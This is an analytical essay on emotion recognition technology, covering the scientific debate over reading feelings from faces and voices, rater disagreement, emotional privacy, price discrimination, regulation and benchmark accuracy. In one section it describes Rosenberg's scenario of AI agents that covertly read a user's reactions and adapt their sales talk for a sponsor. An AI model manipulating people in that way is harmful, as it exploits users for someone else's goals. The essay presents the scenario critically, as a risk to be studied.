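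This is probably the best evidence that facial expressions follow similar patterns in different societies. It addresses the complaint about narrow samples, and no experimenter had told the people in the videos to look angry.

However, nobody asked the people in the videos how they felt. The network labelled expressions as the raters in India would have, and the researchers counted where those expressions occurred. A guest who smiles at a wedding might be happy, or might be smiling because guests are expected to. The judo fighters give some reason to take the second possibility seriously. The 70 per cent figure measures how similar the associations were between regions, not how often a smiling person was happy.

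Later research in the same tradition addresses part of this objection. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) analysed 45,231 videos of people's facial reactions alongside their own reports of what they felt. At least 12 dimensions of facial expression helped distinguish those feelings, despite large differences between individuals. This shows that faces contain more information about feelings than the old six categories can capture, but not that anyone can read a stranger's feelings with confidence.

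*Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* found 28 dimensions of facial expression across six countries. Each dimension is a scale, so a face can show a lot of triumph and a little distress at the same time. Expressions corresponding to 12 English emotion words, including "anger", had shared meanings in all six countries. Five others, including confusion and disappointment, were consistent in direction but not statistically significant in Ethiopia. These results concern how people interpret faces, so they do not establish what the person making the face feels.

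Basic emotion theorists can fairly complain that Barrett and colleagues tested an outdated version of their theory. In an article published alongside the 2019 review, Cowen, Keltner and two co-authors argued that people express emotions through the voice and body as well as the face, in ways that vary with culture and situation. According to the Association for Psychological Science, they too consider six emotion categories and the face alone inadequate. Barrett and colleagues reply that studies of emotions beyond those six use similar methods and have the same weaknesses.

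Adding emotion categories doesn't guarantee clearer signals. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios that covered 13 emotions. Although actors are paid to make emotions visible, only fear, happiness and surprise, and not anger, had moderately reliable and specific expressions.

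The two camps now disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Neither defends a product that assigns one of six emotions to a face without considering context, which is roughly what technology companies were selling in the 2010s.

### When raters disagree

A dataset that keeps only the majority's label treats the outvoted raters as mistaken. Some researchers now think the raters' disagreement is partly information about the recording.

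In *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?*, Inoshita (2026) formalizes this idea by defining the "meaning distribution" of an expression as the spread of labels that raters from some population would give it under fixed instructions. Some of the uncertainty about an expression's meaning comes from asking too few people, and shrinks as the number of raters grows. The rest is disagreement among raters, which remains however many people a developer asks.

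Suppose that 60 per cent of people would call a recording angry and 40 per cent would call it neutral. A panel of 300 raters would estimate that split to within a few percentage points, but people would still disagree about the recording. With only three raters, there is about a 22 per cent chance (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) that all of them would choose "angry" and the dataset would show no disagreement.

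On average, small panels also understate disagreement, which follows from Jensen's inequality. One measure of disagreement is entropy, which is zero when everyone agrees and one bit when people split evenly between two labels. The true entropy for this recording is 0.97 bits, but panels of three would give an average of 0.66.

A model trained on such labels may assign 95 per cent confidence to the speaker being angry. Inoshita's main point is that this confidence is not evidence that the model has recovered what the expression means. A more accurate output would be "60 per cent of listeners would call this angry". However, Inoshita cites earlier work in which large language models captured emotion labels but not the uncertainty around them.

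Inoshita also argues that the person who has an emotion should have the final say over what it means. This depends on a further premise, which Inoshita states openly, that nobody should treat a system's output as authoritative about something the system cannot recover. The caller who is frightened of going overdrawn may have no doubt about it, even while raters split evenly between "angry" and "neutral". Their disagreement shows that the recording is ambiguous to listeners, which is a good reason to ask the caller. But callers won't always know the answer, and people with alexithymia often won't.

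### What better technology could fix

Emotion-reading software has to solve two separate problems, detecting a signal and working out what it means. Better cameras help with detection, which still has room for improvement. Barrett and colleagues report that software agreed with expert coders of facial movements more than 90 per cent of the time on ideal laboratory images, but less than 83 per cent on everyday ones.

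Suppose that people scowl in 35 per cent of angry moments and 10 per cent of other moments, and that customers on a company's video calls are angry a tenth of the time. In 1,000 moments, the 100 angry ones produce 35 scowls and the 900 others produce 90. Only 35 of the 125 scowls, or 28 per cent, come from anger. A system that detected scowls perfectly and reported each one as anger would be wrong nearly three times out of four. A larger dataset would make the 28 per cent estimate more precise but would not raise it.

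Context can change this a lot. Suppose the software also has data showing that a customer is disputing the same bill for the third time, and that such customers are angry half the time. In 1,000 such moments, the 500 angry ones would produce 175 scowls and the other 500 would produce 50, so 78 per cent of scowls would come from anger. Most of the improvement comes from the information about the bill, since the faces are no easier to read. The software would still miss 325 of the 500 angry moments if it relied on scowls. Constructionists would add that the 35 and 10 per cent rates are likely to vary between situations and people, so a system would have to learn them again for each.

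A conversational assistant has some of this context because it can follow the words as well as the voice. Barrett and colleagues concentrated on faces, and their review doesn't settle what a model can infer from a whole conversation. The evidence against reading emotion from a face alone is strong, but extending it to every outward signal would be a mistake.

The dispute has already affected products. Microsoft had advertised the emotions it detected as universal, but in June 2022 it announced that it would retire the features of its Face service that inferred emotional states. It cited privacy concerns, the lack of scientific consensus on the definition of emotions, and the difficulty of generalising across regions and demographic groups. EU lawmakers later listed limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability as shortcomings of emotion recognition systems in a recital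 to the AI Act.

Barrett and colleagues suggest that machines might recognise emotion by combining many weak signals, particularly if researchers study each person separately and in many situations. These signals include facial movements, posture, gait, tone of voice, changes in the nervous system, the person's surroundings and the reactions of anyone nearby. A company that followed this approach might well build a more accurate system, but it would have to collect far more information about its users than a camera pointed at their faces can provide.

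## The case against one-sided reading, even when it is accurate

Suppose a company collects all that information and its system reads every caller correctly, whatever their culture and however bad the line. The objections about scowls and labels would no longer apply. But people might still lose something valuable once others can see through their expressions, and the company might use the readings against them.

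### An apology with a readout

In *Technosocial risks of 'ideal' emotion recognition technologies*, Prégent (2026) develops the first objection through a thought experiment. Her "ideal" system combines several kinds of signal, works in real time, adjusts for differences between individuals and cultures, and is accurate enough for people to trust it. She assumes away the errors to ask whether the reading itself does any harm, and doesn't predict how anyone would build the system. She thinks people who accept Barrett's criticisms can still follow the experiment, because it only requires feelings to be regular enough for a system to sort them into rough categories such as anger or sadness.

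Prégent starts by distinguishing expressions that people can't help from those they make on purpose. A mother may smile to encourage a toddler to take a few more steps, whatever she feels. Engineers prefer spontaneous expressions because these track feelings more closely. But Prégent holds that social life depends mostly on intentional expressions, which people use to apologise, reassure, thank and forgive.

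This work depends on partial opacity. Other people have to understand an expression without seeing everything behind it. A polite smile over mild irritation, for example, can preserve a relationship and leave room to negotiate later. Because observers know their evidence is incomplete, they stay open to correction and sometimes ask what the other person meant. Prégent calls this "epistemic friction" and thinks an ideal system would remove it.

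Suppose someone has hurt a friend and wants to apologise. They lower their gaze, soften their voice and say sorry. They accept they were wrong and intend to behave differently, but they still feel irritated. Ordinarily the friend would judge the apology by how it sounded, the history of the friendship and what happened afterwards. If the friend also has a screen showing "irritation", the apology may fail even though the person meant it.

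Reassurance is a similar case. A clinician who is frightened for a patient may comfort them by speaking calmly and warmly, and Prégent regards this as part of caring for the patient, not as deception. If the patient can see a score for the clinician's fear, the calm voice may no longer comfort them. This case is harder to resolve than the apology. A wise friend could learn to ignore the irritation, but a patient can hardly ignore a clinician's fear, which may be evidence about their illness. Some patients would also say they were entitled to know about it.

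Prégent is especially concerned about what she calls aspirational expressions. People sometimes say "I forgive you" before the resentment has gone, partly to commit themselves to getting over it. A system that reported the resentment would make the statement look false just when the speaker was trying to make it true.

Social norms change, so people might adapt. Friends could learn that someone can be sorry and irritated at once, and stop caring about the readout. Prégent replies that an apology lets people take responsibility for a position before their feelings match it, and that no new custom could preserve this if everybody judged apologies by detected feelings. That seems right, but people might not judge apologies that way. Prégent herself argues that sincerity depends on whether someone stands by what they said over time, and a friend who agreed could see the readout and still accept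 the apology.

Her argument is therefore strongest where the person viewing the readings has a reason to treat them as decisive, as institutions often do. A school that received readings of its teachers might mark one down for feeling irritated, although what matters to the pupils is how well the teacher contained it. Prégent calls this "affective determinism", in which detected feelings become the accepted measure of someone's sincerity or moral standing. Better accuracy makes it more likely, because people have less reason to doubt the readings. She concludes that accuracy doesn't make such a system legitimate and may sometimes be a reason to restrict it. But she accepts that exposing feelings could prevent some harm, for instance when someone hides malice behind politeness. She also accepts that closer scrutiny may be justified in narrow, high-stakes settings with their own standards of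 evidence and accountability.

In each of these examples, someone other than the person being read sees the result. A phone company that keeps its readings to itself won't spoil anyone's apology, but callers also manage the feelings they show to companies. Someone who wants a discount may sound ready to cancel a service they need, and an ideal reader would see through the bluff.

Giving everyone the same technology would make the reading mutual, but it wouldn't help. In her thesis, Prégent imagines a minister who apologises on television after a teenager dies in a knife attack. Viewers use an app to read her emotions, it shows "remorse (10%)", and commentators discuss the score instead of what she said. Nobody has an unfair advantage, so the objection to exposure is partly separate from the objection to one-sidedness.

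### Emotional privacy

Emotional privacy is a claimed right to have one's emotional life protected from unwanted observation, interpretation or interference. Prégent's thesis defends a narrow version, in which a violation occurs only when something defeats a person's "expressive ability", meaning their ability to manage how readable their feelings are. A very broad version would be absurd, since anyone who noticed a friend blushing would violate it. Someone who blushes loses a little privacy but can still laugh it off or change the subject, though neither would make any difference against an ideal reader of emotions.

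Prégent thinks this ability matters because people need it to present themselves as they see fit, to keep their different roles apart, and to take part in the emotional exchanges that hold groups together. One of her examples is Marie, a senior surgeon in the middle of a custody dispute, who has kept the dispute out of the hospital by behaving as people expect a senior surgeon to. Marie arrives at work looking forward to concentrating on her operations. In front of her colleagues, the hospital's monitor displays "Not emotionally ready to proceed", temporarily blocks her from signing pre-operative orders, and invites her to a well-being debrief.

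Prégent accepts that other considerations can outweigh the right, and patients have an interest in whether their surgeon is fit to operate. But even a perfect reading of Marie's feelings would show only that she is upset. The hospital would need separate evidence that she operates worse when upset, and it could have raised the matter in private.

Owning the device doesn't solve the problem either. Another of her characters, Alfred, chooses to wear glasses and a watch that monitor his emotions because he wants to understand his stress. At a dinner with friends, a notification about an "arousal spike (87%)" appears on his phone while his friend's spouse is talking, and two other guests see it, which he never intended.

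### People read each other too

The philosopher Jesper Ryberg has raised a difficulty for arguments of this kind. He asked what makes a security camera in the street worse than a person watching from a window. Unless the two work differently in some way that matters, a privacy theorist can't condemn one and excuse the other. His challenge seems to apply equally to emotion recognition, since people constantly give away their emotions and others constantly read them.

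Annabelle Lever and Benjamin Goold replied to Ryberg that it matters who runs the cameras. A state has coercive power that a neighbour lacks, and it can monitor people and keep the recordings. Ryberg answered that this didn't show how a camera violates anyone's privacy.

Prégent tries to meet his challenge by arguing that human reading is part of an exchange. It depends on context, people revise it, and good manners limit what they do with it. An ideal system would instead produce a diagnosis, continuously and without negotiation. She accepts that each technical improvement may look like a small extension of what people already do, but these improvements can add up to something different, as they did when mobile phones became pocket computers on which calls are a minor function.

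Machines may also detect emotions that people can't. PYMNTS summarises an argument by Georgios Bouchagiar, of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, that police could use AI to infer such emotions, which would extend surveillance from behaviour to unconscious feelings. The window analogy is much less convincing here, because no neighbour could have seen those feelings.

Prégent's reply works for an ideal system partly because she assumes that such a system has already become a different kind of thing. It works less well for a product that is right four times in five, especially since she admits that people can rarely tell when a technology has made that change. Lever and Goold's answer seems better for current products. Although a phone company isn't a state, it can keep a reading, combine it with other records and use it to decide what to offer. These uses matter even if the reading is imperfect.

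### Who has the final say

A person may also disagree with a system's reading of their emotion. Inoshita shares the view, called "affective sovereignty", that the person who has the emotion should have the final say. This view rests on the premise that a system has no authority over what it can't recover. Inoshita defends the premise with the example of a scale marked in grams, which shouldn't be used to settle a dispute about half a gram even if it works perfectly.

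Somebody still has to interpret the emotion, and Inoshita gives this role to the person feeling it, because they know most about their own history, goals and situation, and because a wrong label from outside can distort how they understand themselves. Constructionists might object that people can be wrong about their own emotions too. Inoshita agrees, and compares the person's authority to a responsibility to make sense of their own feelings, which they can do well or badly.

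However, an argument from the limits of measurement fails if a system is perfectly accurate. Inoshita accepts that a system may have some limited authority where little ambiguity remains. Kim's (2026) argument, which Inoshita discusses at length, doesn't depend on those limits. Kim treats the person's authority as an ethical commitment that holds "even when predictive insight is strong", and grounds it in autonomy and dignity. But this won't persuade someone who thinks a jealous man who denies being jealous is simply wrong.

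Inoshita also wants companies to let people correct or reject the emotions that systems attribute to them. To correct the label "angry", the caller would have to tell the company that they were frightened of going overdrawn. An unscrupulous company might find that more useful than the original error. The caller would be safer with a right to delete the label without supplying another.

### Influence that adjusts to the listener

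Rosenberg is more concerned about power. In the feedback loop he compares to a thermostat, a paying sponsor sets the target, and the system adjusts the user as a thermostat adjusts the temperature of a house.

He gives the example of a man who wants a new car and is sitting in a coffeehouse, wearing augmented reality glasses, which add computer-generated objects and people to what he sees. While he is looking elsewhere, the system adds a realistic couple at the next table. They make small talk until his gaze, his pupils or a slight smile indicates that he is listening, then start discussing how happy they are with their new car. If his attention rises when they mention the engine, they talk about performance. If it falls when they mention the sound system, they drop the subject. The man does not know that he is part of a sales conversation.

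Little of this requires the system to identify what he feels. It only has to detect which subjects hold his attention, which it can do without naming the state that a wider pupil indicates. The dispute between Ekman's followers and the constructionists therefore weakens Rosenberg's argument much less than it weakens a product's claim to detect anger.

Repetition can also make up for poor readings. If each reading of whether a tactic is working were right only 60 per cent of the time, and the errors were independent, the majority of 25 readings would be right about 85 per cent of the time. Real errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because software that misreads a person's face once may well misread it the same way again. But daily use still gives a platform many chances to learn whether a tactic works on a particular user.

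Emotional asymmetry is only one of the advantages on Rosenberg's list. An AI agent might also have a profile of the user's interests, training in sales tactics, and more facts than anyone could check during a conversation. In the coffeehouse, knowing that the man wants a car may help the system more than anything it learns from his pupils. So it is unclear how much of the danger would disappear if the system couldn't read emotion.

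Rosenberg proposes a ban on real-time feedback loops in which AI agents optimise their persuasive impact. He would also limit the use of emotional data and require companies to tell users whenever they monitor emotional reactions. But an AI tutor runs a similar loop when it detects that a student is confused and tries another explanation. The two loops differ in whether the goal serves the user or somebody else, and users can't observe the goal. Companion apps raise the same problem if their goal is to keep people talking.

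### What a reading is worth to a seller

The effect of one-sided reading is easier to calculate for prices than for persuasion. Suppose a service costs nothing to provide. Half of the buyers are desperate and value it at 100, while the other half value it at 60. Nobody will pay more than the service is worth to them.

A seller who can't tell the buyers apart should charge 60. Everyone buys, so the seller earns 60 per buyer. Charging 100 would attract only the desperate half and earn an average of 50. At 60, the desperate buyers each get something worth 100 to them and the others break even, so buyers gain 20 on average. The total value is 80 per buyer.

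Now suppose the seller can read desperation with 80 per cent accuracy in both groups, and charges 100 to everyone who seems desperate and 60 to everyone else. Among 100 buyers:

- 40 desperate buyers pay 100.
- 10 desperate buyers pay only 60, because the system misreads them.
- 40 of the other buyers pay 60.
- The last 10 aren't desperate but receive an offer of 100, and walk away.

The seller takes 7,000, or 70 per person. Only the 10 desperate buyers whom the system missed gain anything: 40 each, or an average of 4 across all 100 people. Total value per person falls from 80 to 74, because 10 people go without a service that was worth 60 to them and would have cost nothing to provide.

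If the accuracy is *q*, the seller earns 30 + 50*q* per buyer. Reading pays when this exceeds 60, which requires accuracy above 60 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent that tossing a coin would achieve.

| Accuracy of the readings | Seller earns | Buyers keep | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No readings | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| 60% | 60 | 8 | 68 |
| 80% | 70 | 4 | 74 |
| 100% | 80 | 0 | 80 |

Society loses most when the system reads emotions just accurately enough to be worth using. At just over 60 per cent accuracy, the seller gains almost nothing, but buyers lose 12 on average. Greater accuracy reduces the waste because the system drives away fewer people by mistake, but it also takes more from buyers, who keep nothing when the readings are perfect.

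Critics have shown that scowls are a poor guide to anger, but not that poor signals are harmless. Suppose a sign of desperation is as weak as the scowl in the earlier example, appearing in 35 per cent of desperate buyers and 10 per cent of the others. A seller who charged 100 to everyone who showed it, and 60 to the rest, would earn 64 per buyer. The seller would miss most of the desperate buyers but still earn more than without the sign.

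These results depend on the numbers. If only one buyer in ten were desperate, the readings would have to be right about 93 per cent of the time to be profitable, because otherwise the seller would drive away too many ordinary customers. The seller could still profit from less accurate readings by acting only on the clearest signs. Suppose that, among 1,000 buyers, it identified just 30 of the 100 desperate ones and wrongly flagged 9 of the other 900. It would gain 1,200 from the 30 and lose 540 from the 9.

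Readings can also benefit buyers. If the less desperate half valued the service at 40 instead of 60, a seller without readings would charge 100 and lose those buyers. With readings that were right 80 per cent of the time, it would charge 40 to those who seemed less desperate and 100 to the rest. Averaged over all buyers, the seller's earnings would rise from 50 to 60, the buyers' gain from zero to 6, and total value from 50 to 66. Student discounts have a similar effect, which is why few economists would condemn every form of price discrimination.

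Competition might also protect buyers. Hepner (2026) told a US Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Lee A. Hepner* that charging people different prices requires some market power. A rival who offered the service to everyone for 60 would attract the customers the first seller was charging 100. But desperate people are probably the least likely to shop around, which gives the seller some power over the customers it wants to charge more.

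Secrecy also helps the seller, because buyers who knew that sounding desperate would cost them 40 would try to sound calm. An ideal reader would take away that defence by defeating expressive ability in Prégent's sense, which connects the two objections.

### Two Facebook cases

Critics often cite two episodes at Facebook as evidence that this kind of manipulation has already happened. In January 2012 the company ran a week-long experiment on the news feeds of 689,003 users without telling them. It showed some users fewer posts containing positive words and others fewer posts containing negative words. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. People who saw fewer positive posts then used slightly fewer positive words themselves, about one fewer per thousand words written, and slightly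 more negative ones.

The experiment showed that a platform could change what people wrote, without their noticing, by adjusting what they saw. Inoshita cites it as evidence that emotion spreads socially, but the researchers counted words and did not measure feelings. Someone whose friends all seem gloomy might post less cheerfully out of tact. The effect was also tiny, and Facebook did not adapt the feeds to each person's mood or test whether anyone bought more.

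The second case became public in May 2017, when *The Australian* reported on a leaked document from Facebook's Australian office. According to the newspaper, the document described how the company could work out when teenagers felt "insecure" or "worthless" or needed "a confidence boost". Facebook replied that it had no tools for targeting people by emotional state, that it had never used the analysis to target advertisements, and that the data were anonymous and aggregated.

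The document is good evidence that people inside the company thought advertisers would be interested in young people's insecurities. It doesn't establish that the readings were accurate, that any advertiser used them or that any teenager bought something as a result. Rosenberg's loop would require a system to read people individually and act on the results to influence them. In the 2012 experiment, Facebook influenced people without reading them individually. In 2017 it described reading people but said it hadn't acted on the results.

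### Pricing and advertising since 2025

More recent evidence comes mainly from a US investigation of "surveillance pricing", companies' use of personal data to set prices. *Surveillance Pricing 6(b) Study* (2025) presented initial findings by staff at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. According to *Written Testimony of Dr. Lindsay Owens, Ph.D* (2026), the agency had ordered documents from companies including Mastercard, Accenture and McKinsey. Owens runs an economic policy think tank and wants Congress to ban surveillance pricing.

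Companies can infer a user's emotional state without a camera or a microphone. Owens told senators that companies track whether a shopper's cursor hovers over the "buy" button or drifts towards the exit. They can use such data to infer traits including emotional state, purchase intent and willingness to pay. *FTC surveillance pricing study finds personal data is used*, a summary by the law firm McCarter & English, also includes emotional state among the things that companies can infer from online behaviour. Hedges (2026), who testified at the same Senate hearing as Owens, listed "inferred emotional state" among the data that large digital platforms collect.

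It is much less clear that anyone has charged a customer more because of an inferred emotion. In a dissent, FTC commissioner Andrew Ferguson objected to publishing the findings early and noted that staff still had work to do on identifying "more definitive impacts to prices". Owens reports that the firms in the study claimed to increase clients' revenue by 2 to 5 per cent and margins by 1 to 4 per cent. These self-reported figures cover services that use many kinds of data, so they don't measure what emotional information adds.

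The documented examples mostly involve other signals. Hepner describes a lawsuit in which Californian prosecutors accused Target of raising prices in its app, sometimes by $100, once customers came near a store, because it predicted they were less likely to go elsewhere. Target settled before any court ruled on the merits. The FTC's staff described how a retailer might show new parents more expensive baby thermometers if they chose rushed delivery. The example closest to detecting desperation is an allegation that Uber charges riders more when their phone batteries are low. Uber says that low batteries and higher fares are merely correlated.

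These examples suggest one reason emotion-based pricing might be rare. A seller wants to know how much a buyer needs a product, and the buyer's location or request for fast delivery may be a cheaper and better guide than tone of voice. The calculation about desperate buyers also applies to these signals. Emotion recognition would add to the problem mainly where it detected a need that the other data missed.

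Owens describes cameras and screens used for advertising in grocery shops, installed with the companies CoolerX and VSBLTY. They estimate shoppers' age, gender, income and race and record how long shoppers look at a product. VSBLTY claimed "significant sales growth" from one such partnership. Hepner mentions gambling sites that may offer a special deal when a customer moves the cursor to close the window. This is fairly close to a single turn of Rosenberg's loop, since the site detects that the customer is about to leave and responds at once. But the site responds to a cursor movement and doesn't need to infer what the customer feels.

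Evidence on emotionally adaptive persuasion is thinner still. *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (Pi, Turkay and Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2025) reports on a British workshop where 13 experts identified "emotional data exploitation" as a risk of AI systems that build long relationships with users. The workshop took no measurements, and Pi and colleagues note that most participants worked on AI safety or critical theory about AI, which may explain why they rarely disagreed. *A Duty of Loyalty for Emotion Data* (2025) calls such data "irresistible for companies to use to their advantage". That reasonably describes the incentive but doesn't establish how often companies act on it.

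American regulators have started with disclosure. In August 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on personalised pricing, which it describes as using personal data to set prices at what a company believes an individual is willing to spend. DLA Piper's *FTC seeks comment on proposed enforcement policy statement regarding personalized pricing* (2026) reports that the commission approved the proposal by two votes to none and invited comments until 25 September. According to Baker McKenzie's *FTC proposes enforcement framework for personalized pricing* (2026), the proposal doesn't ban the practice, but where consumers reasonably expect prices not to vary with their data, companies should disclose that a price is personalised, the basis for it, and the types of data used. A buyer told that "inferred emotional state" had affected an offer could try again in a calmer voice.

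### Where the cases part

Defenders of emotion-reading machines, scientists who doubt that outward signals reveal emotion, and critics who object even to accurate readings could agree on a good deal. A seizure watch that alerts its wearer would trouble few of them, and hardly anyone defends secretly charging frightened people more. Their remaining disagreements turn largely on four questions:

- **How accurate are the readings?** The scientific objection depends on this most. A seller can profit from readings only a little better than chance, whereas Prégent's concern grows as accuracy improves.
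- **What can users tell about the machine?** The argument from user choice requires people to know roughly what they are choosing. If they could see the readings and understand the system's goals, Rosenberg's objection would lose much of its force, but the minister's apology would still fail.
- **Do companies exploit what they read?** The incentive is clear, but well-documented cases are scarce, and most of those about prices involve signals other than emotion.
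- **Do rules work?** Someone who values the benefits can accept the risk of abuse if regulators can detect and punish it. This is difficult when the person who pays more never learns why.

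## How accurate emotion recognition is, and for whom

Emotient's face classifier, Facet, identified the right emotion 97 per cent of the time in one study and 62 per cent of the time in another. The first study used photographs of people posing, while about half of the videos in the second showed people reacting to film clips. Both figures appear in *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers* (Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues, 2020).

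Accuracy always means agreement with an answer that somebody has recorded, and claims about emotion recognition often confuse three kinds of answer:

- In a test on posed expressions, the software has to name the emotion that someone was trying to show, which raters have often confirmed.
- In a test on natural behaviour, it has to match the label that raters chose after watching or listening.
- In a test against self-report, it has to match what the person says they felt.

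Only self-report bears directly on how a particular caller feels.

Many recent studies report an F1 score instead of a percentage of correct answers. For anger, precision is the share of the software's "angry" labels that are right, and recall is the share of angry clips that it finds. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low. Researchers usually calculate F1 for each emotion and take the average, so that software can't score well just by recognising the most common emotion.

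### Posed expressions and written scenarios

Software is most accurate on exaggerated expressions. Dupré and colleagues cite a test in which a forerunner of Facet identified 89 per cent of intense, stereotypical expressions but only 21 per cent of subtle ones. People identified 88 per cent of the intense expressions and 79 per cent of the subtle ones, so the subtle expressions did contain usable information.

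Results for acted speech vary widely. *VoxEmo* (Zhang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) used 35 collections of emotional speech in 15 languages to test two open models that accept audio. After further training on each collection, the better model, Qwen2-Audio, averaged an F1 score of 66 out of 100 on acted recordings. It scored nearly 100 on one collection of acted English speech and 11 on another.

Without that training, the scores depended heavily on how the researchers worded their instructions. On 11 collections, changing the wording changed Qwen2-Audio's score by more than 20 points. A company that rents a general-purpose voice model and writes its own instructions therefore can't assume that a published score applies to its product.

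Acted speech also tests the slightly odd skill of recognizing emotion from tone alone, since actors typically read the same sentences in every emotion. When Zhang and colleagues told Qwen2-Audio to transcribe the words first, it did worse on 22 of the 28 acted collections but better on six of the seven natural ones. A phone assistant can use both words and tone, and real callers choose words that fit their mood.

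Sensors on the body haven't solved the problem either. Nierula, Tomotaki-Dawoud and colleagues (2026), in *Occlusion-Robust Multimodal Emotion Recognition in VR*, studied people wearing virtual reality headsets, which hide the eyes and forehead from a camera. They recorded electrical activity in the facial muscles of 20 volunteers, who tried to feel and then show the emotions in a series of photographs. Combining these signals with video of the lower face gave an F1 score of 51 per cent across seven categories, compared with 41 for video alone and 43 for the muscle signals alone. The final test covered only two people, so the score could easily be different with two others.

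For text, the closest equivalent to a posed expression is a written scenario with an answer key. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave six language models five psychological tests of emotional intelligence. The models averaged 81 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for people in the tests' original validation studies.

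Two of the five tests ask what somebody feels in a given situation. In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves a man's workplace, and the test-taker has to choose whether the man most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The other three tests ask what a person should think or do about an emotion, which is useful knowledge for an assistant but isn't emotion recognition.

Some of the questions may have been in the models' training data, since the question lists for several tests are available online. But ChatGPT-4 also wrote new versions of all five tests, and 467 people found these about as difficult overall as the originals. That suggests the models learned a good deal about emotions and didn't just memorise the answers.

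Choosing the right answer about a scenario is still much easier than reading a live person. The scenario's writer has already chosen the relevant facts and put them into words, whereas nobody tells the phone assistant that the caller is frightened of going overdrawn. The man with the unpleasant supervisor also has no feelings that could prove the answer key wrong. Schlegel and colleagues left out the one part of their test battery that measures recognition of emotion from nonverbal cues, so the 81 per cent figure doesn't cover faces or voices.

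Some evidence suggests that models do worse on less tidy scenarios. In *How Emotional AI Fails Without Sounding Broken*, R. S. Kim (2026) tested Mistral-7B, a small model, on emotional situations that became steadily more ambiguous and contradictory. Human raters scored the model's interpretations from 0 (coherent) to 3 (collapsed), and the average rose from 0.16 in the easiest condition to 2.92 in the hardest. The replies often still sounded caring. Kim tested only this model, and larger ones may do much better.

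### Natural behaviour, as raters see it

Dupré and colleagues compared eight commercial face classifiers with 14 human observers. Of their 937 videos, 467 showed people posing the six basic emotions and 470 showed students watching scenes from films and television. The observers chose the expected label 72 per cent of the time. The classifiers ranged from 48 per cent for CrowdEmotion to 62 per cent for Facet, with Microsoft's service at 53. The two best classifiers came close to the human observers on posed expressions, but most classifiers did worse on spontaneous ones.

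Facet is no longer on sale and Microsoft has retired its emotion features, so these scores are now mainly of historical interest. They are also less informative than they look. The people who compiled the spontaneous videos decided which emotion each one showed without checking with the students. Of the 470 videos, 196 were labelled "happiness" and only three "anger". Software that labelled every video "happiness" would have been right 42 per cent of the time, and three videos are too few to show whether a product detects anger.

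Voice models have the same difficulty with spontaneous behaviour. Qwen2-Audio averaged 66 on acted speech but only 40 on the seven collections that Zhang and colleagues class as "in the wild". That label is loose, because two of the seven come from television. One of these, MELD, consists of scenes from the sitcom *Friends*, in which the actors respond to each other but the emotions are scripted.

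General-purpose models that accept video have done somewhat better than guessing on similar material. *MME-Emotion* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 6,500 clips. The tasks included recognising emotions, judging whether a speaker was positive or negative, and working out what the speaker intended. The models could choose from a list of labels. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 39 per cent for recognition, and the average across models was 29 per cent.

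GPT-4o scored 28 per cent for emotion recognition, but 80 per cent of its reasoning steps were judged correct. The judge was also GPT-4o, though its judgments closely matched those of five human experts on a sample. A model can correctly describe a tight jaw and a raised voice and still choose the wrong emotion, so a convincing explanation is poor evidence that the model has identified the emotion correctly.

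*E3mo-Bench* (Gao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 2,524 videos. GPT-5.4 correctly answered 70 per cent of the questions about people's emotions in a single clip. Guessing would have scored 40 per cent because many questions needed only a yes or no, so the model's score was about halfway between guessing and perfect. On questions that required comparing two clips, the best model scored 55 per cent, and guessing would again have scored 40. When GPT-5.4 had to name the emotions in its own words, it scored 53 out of 100 on a measure that gives some credit for near misses.

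These scores could be too low, because GPT-5.4 worked without sound and developers have since released stronger models. They could also be too high, because GPT-5.4 helped draft the emotion labels for most of the clips. People then checked the labels, but a model has an advantage in a test whose answers it helped write. The rise from 39 per cent in 2025 to 70 per cent in 2026 isn't a measure of progress, because the questions were different.

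The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of model. *MER-R1* (Han, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a specialist model that scored 83 on four collections of clips labelled with basic emotions. That score was its hit rate, the share of correct emotions the model named, ignoring any wrong ones it added. A model that described an angry speaker as angry, sad, afraid and surprised would have a hit rate of 100, but its precision would be 25 per cent, giving an F1 score of 40. When Han and colleagues rescored their own model with F1, it scored 60.

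Test designers may also leave out the hardest cases. VoxEmo excludes recordings from one large podcast collection if the raters did not agree on an emotion. A phone assistant has to deal with callers whose emotions are unclear, and will probably be less accurate than it was in testing if such callers are common.

A new benchmark does not necessarily contain new evidence about emotion. *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) lists more than a dozen recent benchmarks, many of which reuse older datasets. Both VoxEmo and MME-Emotion draw on IEMOCAP, a set of acted conversations from 2008.

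### What people say they feel

Few studies test software against people's own reports of their emotions. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) does so for speech. The researchers trained models on podcast recordings that raters had scored for arousal and valence, then tested them on MuSE, a collection of 273 unscripted monologues. The speakers had rated their own arousal and valence after each monologue.

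El-Tawil and colleagues measured agreement with the concordance correlation coefficient, or CCC:

CCC = 2 × covariance / (variance of the predictions + variance of the ratings + the squared difference between their averages)

A concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) of 1 means the predictions match the ratings exactly, and 0 means no agreement. Unlike an ordinary correlation, the CCC falls if the software consistently rates everyone as more agitated than they say they are.

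| What the model predicted on MuSE | Agreement with raters | Agreement with the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Arousal, from the voice | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Valence, from the voice | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Arousal, from the words | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Valence, from the words | 0.62 | 0.32 |

The most striking result is in the top row. The model could tell fairly well who sounded agitated to other people, but its estimates were almost unrelated to how agitated the speakers said they felt. A company that tested the model only against raters' judgments would not discover this problem.

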